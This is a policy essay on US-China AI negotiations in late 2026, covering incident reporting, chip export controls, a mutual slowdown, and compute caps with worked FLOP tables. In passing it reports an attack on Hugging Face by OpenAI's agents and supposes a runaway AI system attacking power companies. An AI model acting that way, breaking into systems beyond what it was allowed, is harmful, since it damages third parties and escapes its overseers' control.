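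By early December, neither side appeared to have announced that this round had taken place. On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the round. It reports that Xi appealed in general terms for the countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Five days later, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month. Officials may have met quietly or may count the presidents' conversation as the round,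 but they have published no result.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the November 2024 accord, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). But the details come only from Bessent, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

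None of this limits AI development. Either country may still train a model of any size, by any method, without telling the other. Requiring an officer to approve a strike does not limit the model that recommended it. The governments have not agreed to any inspections or penalties, and the United States tightened its restrictions on chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

Public statements about the incident channel also don't specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz adds that nobody has defined which incidents call for an alert. The channel will be useful only if both governments have told someone to answer it. The two countries' defence ministries have had a hotline since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese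 balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents may be a better precedent. Governments concluded it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. The convention requires the responsible state to report the time, place and nature of any accident that may send radiation across a border. An AI agreement could require similar reports, for example when an AI system breaks into computers abroad. Theft of model weights would be harder to include, because the government receiving the warning might be responsible for the theft.

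Because the AI talks are held inside the trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks too. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over a separate dispute, US weapons sales to Taiwan. Bessent also doesn't control chip licences, the thing China would most want from him. The Commerce Department does, and he has publicly disagreed with its head, Howard Lutnick, over them. Only the president can settle their disagreement, and he and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

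### What China asks for

The fullest account of Chinese aims for the November round is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. It draws partly on people close to the negotiations. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviours show that a model is out of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. The post also calls for more countries to have a voice.

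These aims go further on incidents than anything the White House has described. A strict duty to report incidents would probably have fallen mainly on the United States in 2026, since the most serious one publicly known was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But Chinese companies disclose much less about their safety problems, so the United States might learn more from such a duty than China would.

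In the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, though he thinks American policy stands in the way. The idea may be more promising than it sounds, because Bessent also expects the dialogue to cover testing before release. China already makes companies register generative AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public, although these rules mostly concern political content.

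China's broader position dates from October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, and favours an institution under the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Trump, by contrast, opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

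China's principles clearly rule out a coalition of democracies that writes the rules and invites China later. Taken literally, they also rule out MIRI's plan, in which the United States and China would decide what everyone else may train. But governments can be flexible about such principles. In the 1960s China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but in 1992 it joined as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. China may object less to a privileged group if it can join as a founding member.

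The Cold War may be a less persuasive model in Beijing than it is to the Americans who recommend it. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts its author's exchange with a Chinese counterpart. Told that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, and few historians would blame arms control for the Soviet collapse. But a government that shared this view would examine any American proposal for signs that it is meant to weaken China.

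American sceptics have the opposite worry. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia argues that China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is not very willing to make strong commitments and keep them. He may be right. Since at least 2023, China has called for AI to stay under human control, but it has not offered to open a data centre to foreign inspectors. The United States has not offered this either, so neither country's willingness has really been tested.

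### A slowdown combined with chip controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing AI development and asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. The November sequel again pairs a slowdown with tighter controls. If American companies are to use part of their lead to proceed more cautiously, it makes sense for them to want the longest possible lead.

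*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry was treating one executive's essay as if it were government policy. Still, the Chinese researchers gathered by the state newspaper Global Times to comment on the essay made some fair points. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, said that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation will eventually be needed while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

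Amodei's position is consistent as advice to Washington, but it gives Beijing little reason to agree. The controls would begin now, and any agreement with authoritarian governments would come later. If Chinese officials expect the controls to continue whatever China does, accepting limits would only add a second restriction.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, would use the controls to obtain a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), they argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle Chinese progress, and to use that threat to get an agreement that slows both countries. They had already argued for collaboration over a race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March 2025), after the Chinese company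 DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models.

Some invented numbers show why it matters whether the controls are conditional. Suppose China values racing at 6 with its present access to chips and at 3 under much tighter controls. It values accepting limits at 5 if the controls then ease and at 2 if they stay. Without a threat, China races, because 6 is more than 5. If the tighter controls apply regardless, it also races, because 3 is more than 2. China accepts the limits only if the tighter controls apply when it refuses and ease when it agrees, because it then gets 5 instead of 3.

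But the threat can fail in several ways. Throttling has to bring the value of racing below 5, which it won't do if smuggling and Chinese-made chips fill the gap. The agreement has to be worth more than 3, so China might refuse a deal that fixed it in second place, even under heavy pressure. And China has to believe that the controls would ease. The American government has changed its chip rules about once a year or more since 2022, and a promise to relax them might not survive the next scandal or election. The November restrictions on remote access also weaken the threat, because a deal would now spare China from them only if Washington offered to remove them.

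China can make threats too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which chip factories and many weapons need, and in October 2025 it announced export rules broad enough to cover foreign chipmakers. It suspended the strictest rules as part of the trade truce, but could reimpose them if the United States tried to hold back Chinese AI.

Other proposals would begin with much less. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to explore a slowdown, starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy suggests exchanging information about risks and how to assess them, without expecting any agreement at first. The Council on Foreign Relations paper favours narrow talks with maximum pressure. All three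 are compatible with what the governments have set up, but only the Center for American Progress would include a slowdown in the talks.

### Would a slowdown be a gift to China?

Many American officials fear that slowing down would hand China the lead. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

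The fear is justified if the United States slows down alone, because the delay uses up its lead. If both countries slow down equally, the lead gets longer in calendar time. A Chinese laboratory 93 days behind, the gap Raschka measured on 3 December, would need 186 days to reach the same American model if both countries worked at half speed. A mutual slowdown would therefore not favor China, and Chinese officials could object that it doubled the time they would spend behind.

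The objection that a mutual slowdown would be a gift to China depends mostly on how quickly inspectors could detect cheating. If China secretly continued at full speed, it would catch up within months. The objection is therefore weak if inspectors could find a large hidden training run within a few weeks, but very strong if they would need a year.

### Who has more to bargain with

The United States has far more computing power than China. By Epoch AI's count, China has about 6% of the world's frontier AI chips, though smuggled chips could raise that share. Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

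The gap between models is much smaller, between two and nine months by the estimates already discussed. If the compute used in the biggest training runs grew fourfold a year, a site with 7% of the leader's capacity would be almost two years behind (log 14.3 / log 4 ≈ 1.9). The likely reasons China's models are closer than that are efficient methods, learning from American models' outputs, rented or smuggled chips, and perhaps a willingness to use a larger share of the available chips for training.

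The strength of the American position depends on which of these matters most. If Chinese laboratories have kept up mainly by using chips abroad and copying American models, Washington can threaten to close both routes, and China has a good reason to negotiate before that happens. If they have kept up mainly through better algorithms, the threat is weaker, and tighter controls could even encourage more work on algorithms. Nobody outside the laboratories can separate these causes well. The November rule on remote access will provide some evidence in 2027, when Chinese companies have to do without the chips they rent abroad.

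Chips may also be a less attractive offer than American planners assume. When Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Rush Doshi, a former White House official, warned that American hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race", given China's strengths in engineering and electricity (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eleven months later, Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Chinese buyers could also have been waiting for better terms, or renting what they needed. But if the government is turning down chips it could have, promising more won't win many concessions.

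A large gap gives Chinese leaders a reason to accept limits, because it makes continued competition look expensive and possibly hopeless. But any agreement based on present positions would make China's disadvantage permanent, which is a reason to refuse. Which reason is stronger depends less on the size of the gap than on whether China expects it to widen or narrow.

Suppose China has 7 units of computing power for every 100 in the United States. Freezing that ratio would benefit China if it expects to have only 4 in three years without an agreement, but not if it expects to have 30. The forecast that Anthropic cites, in which Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in 2027, would make a freeze attractive. The scarcity of H200 orders suggests that Chinese officials don't believe that forecast, or that they care more about independence than about the next few years. American officials who want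 a deal might therefore do better to convince China that it can't catch up soon than to widen the gap, though widening the gap is one way to convince it.

The gap also affects what the United States will accept. A government that believes it is winning sees little reason to stop, unless it thinks its own companies might lose control of what they build. Of the reasons under discussion, only shared danger would make both sides want the same limit. Xi, in his repeated phrase about human control, and Bessent, in his about "human judgment firmly in command", have at least acknowledged that danger.

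### Three kinds of deal

Three kinds of agreement are possible, and they ask very different things of each side.

| Deal | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | Who is likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cap for both | The use of its extra computing power for larger training runs | Larger runs later, and secrecy about its data centres | The United States, especially if the cap is low |
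| Caps that preserve the American lead | Some speed | The chance to catch up while the deal lasts | China |
| Incident reporting alone | Secrecy about accidents | Secrecy about accidents | Probably neither |

An equal cap can affect the two countries unequally. Suppose the largest American site has the computing power of a million H100 chips and the largest Chinese site has that of 70,000, with each chip doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

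| Cap on one training run | Time at the American site | Time at the Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 17 minutes | 4 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 12 days | 165 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 116 days | 4.5 years |

A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would apply equally to both countries, but for years only the United States could easily reach it. At 10²⁷, the threshold in Intelsat for AGI, China could train two models a year at this site while the Americans trained about thirty, so American researchers would learn much more from trial and error. At 10²⁴, the level of MIRI's ban, both countries could easily reach the cap, and the American advantage in training would almost disappear.

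Because China is weak in chips, it has reason to prefer a low cap, which would put it on more equal terms with the United States. But a low cap is harder to check, so China would have to accept more inspection. The United States would give up more under a low cap, but the inspections would make it more certain of what China is doing. This may be the most useful trade available to the negotiators, though nobody knows whether either government would make it.

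A training cap would leave the United States with far more computing power than China for running AI. With fourteen times as many chips, it could run roughly fourteen times as many copies of an equally capable model, in research, business or war. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for a limit on total chips too, or for permission to buy more.

The United States would find it much easier to accept caps that preserve its lead, and there is a precedent for such an unequal agreement. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because he knew Japan couldn't afford to outbuild the United States. In return, the Americans offered to scrap ships they were already building, and both they and the British agreed not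 to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific.

The treaty ended a naval race and lasted about fourteen years. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a national humiliation, and in December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave at the end of 1936. The case supports Goldstein and Salib's use of the word "permanently". A country may accept second place for a time if it expects to do worse in a race and gets something it values in return. It is less likely to accept second place permanently, and even if one government does, a later one may reject the arrangement.

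Fourteen years would allow a great deal of work on AI safety. The main difficulty is that a country that left an AI agreement with its chips intact could start a large training run the same day, whereas battleships took years to build and were easy to count. Chinese leaders would also have to believe they are losing before they accepted unequal caps, and the recent gap between models gives them little reason to think so.

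The two governments have already more or less chosen incident reporting alone. It requires each to give up some secrecy, but neither has to slow its AI development. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing mistaking a runaway American system's attack on Chinese power companies for an act of war. Yuyuan Tantian supports it, arguing that governments can't learn how risks develop without a record of cases, and can't control what they don't understand.

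Reporting doesn't slow development, however, and it may give governments an excuse to avoid harder questions. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but they didn't limit their long-range missiles until nine years later, which would be a very long delay in AI. Reporting is worth having for its own sake, and a series of honest reports from both sides might persuade leaders that they share a problem. But the founders of a regime shouldn't count on reporting alone to lead to limits.

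### A deal China might accept

A middle course would be for both countries to accept the same cap on training for a fixed term. For two years, for example, neither would train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Both would admit inspectors on the same day, which avoids the Baruch Plan's mistake of letting the strongest party disarm last. In return for inspection, the United States would sell chips to monitored sites in China. The Chinese site with 70,000 H100-equivalents would need about 123,000 more to finish a training run at the cap in 60 days instead of 165. In November, Washington agreed to allow well over twice that many chips into Qatar, though those chips may not be equally powerful.

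Such a deal would not leave China permanently second, and the United States would give up much less than it would under a halt. Washington would still be hard to persuade, because the chips would look like a reward to a rival and would stay in China if the agreement collapsed. Americans would want chips that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip; Nvidia denied that the chip had them. China would be very unlikely to buy chips that openly had those functions unless American data centres ran on the same kind and China held one of the keys.
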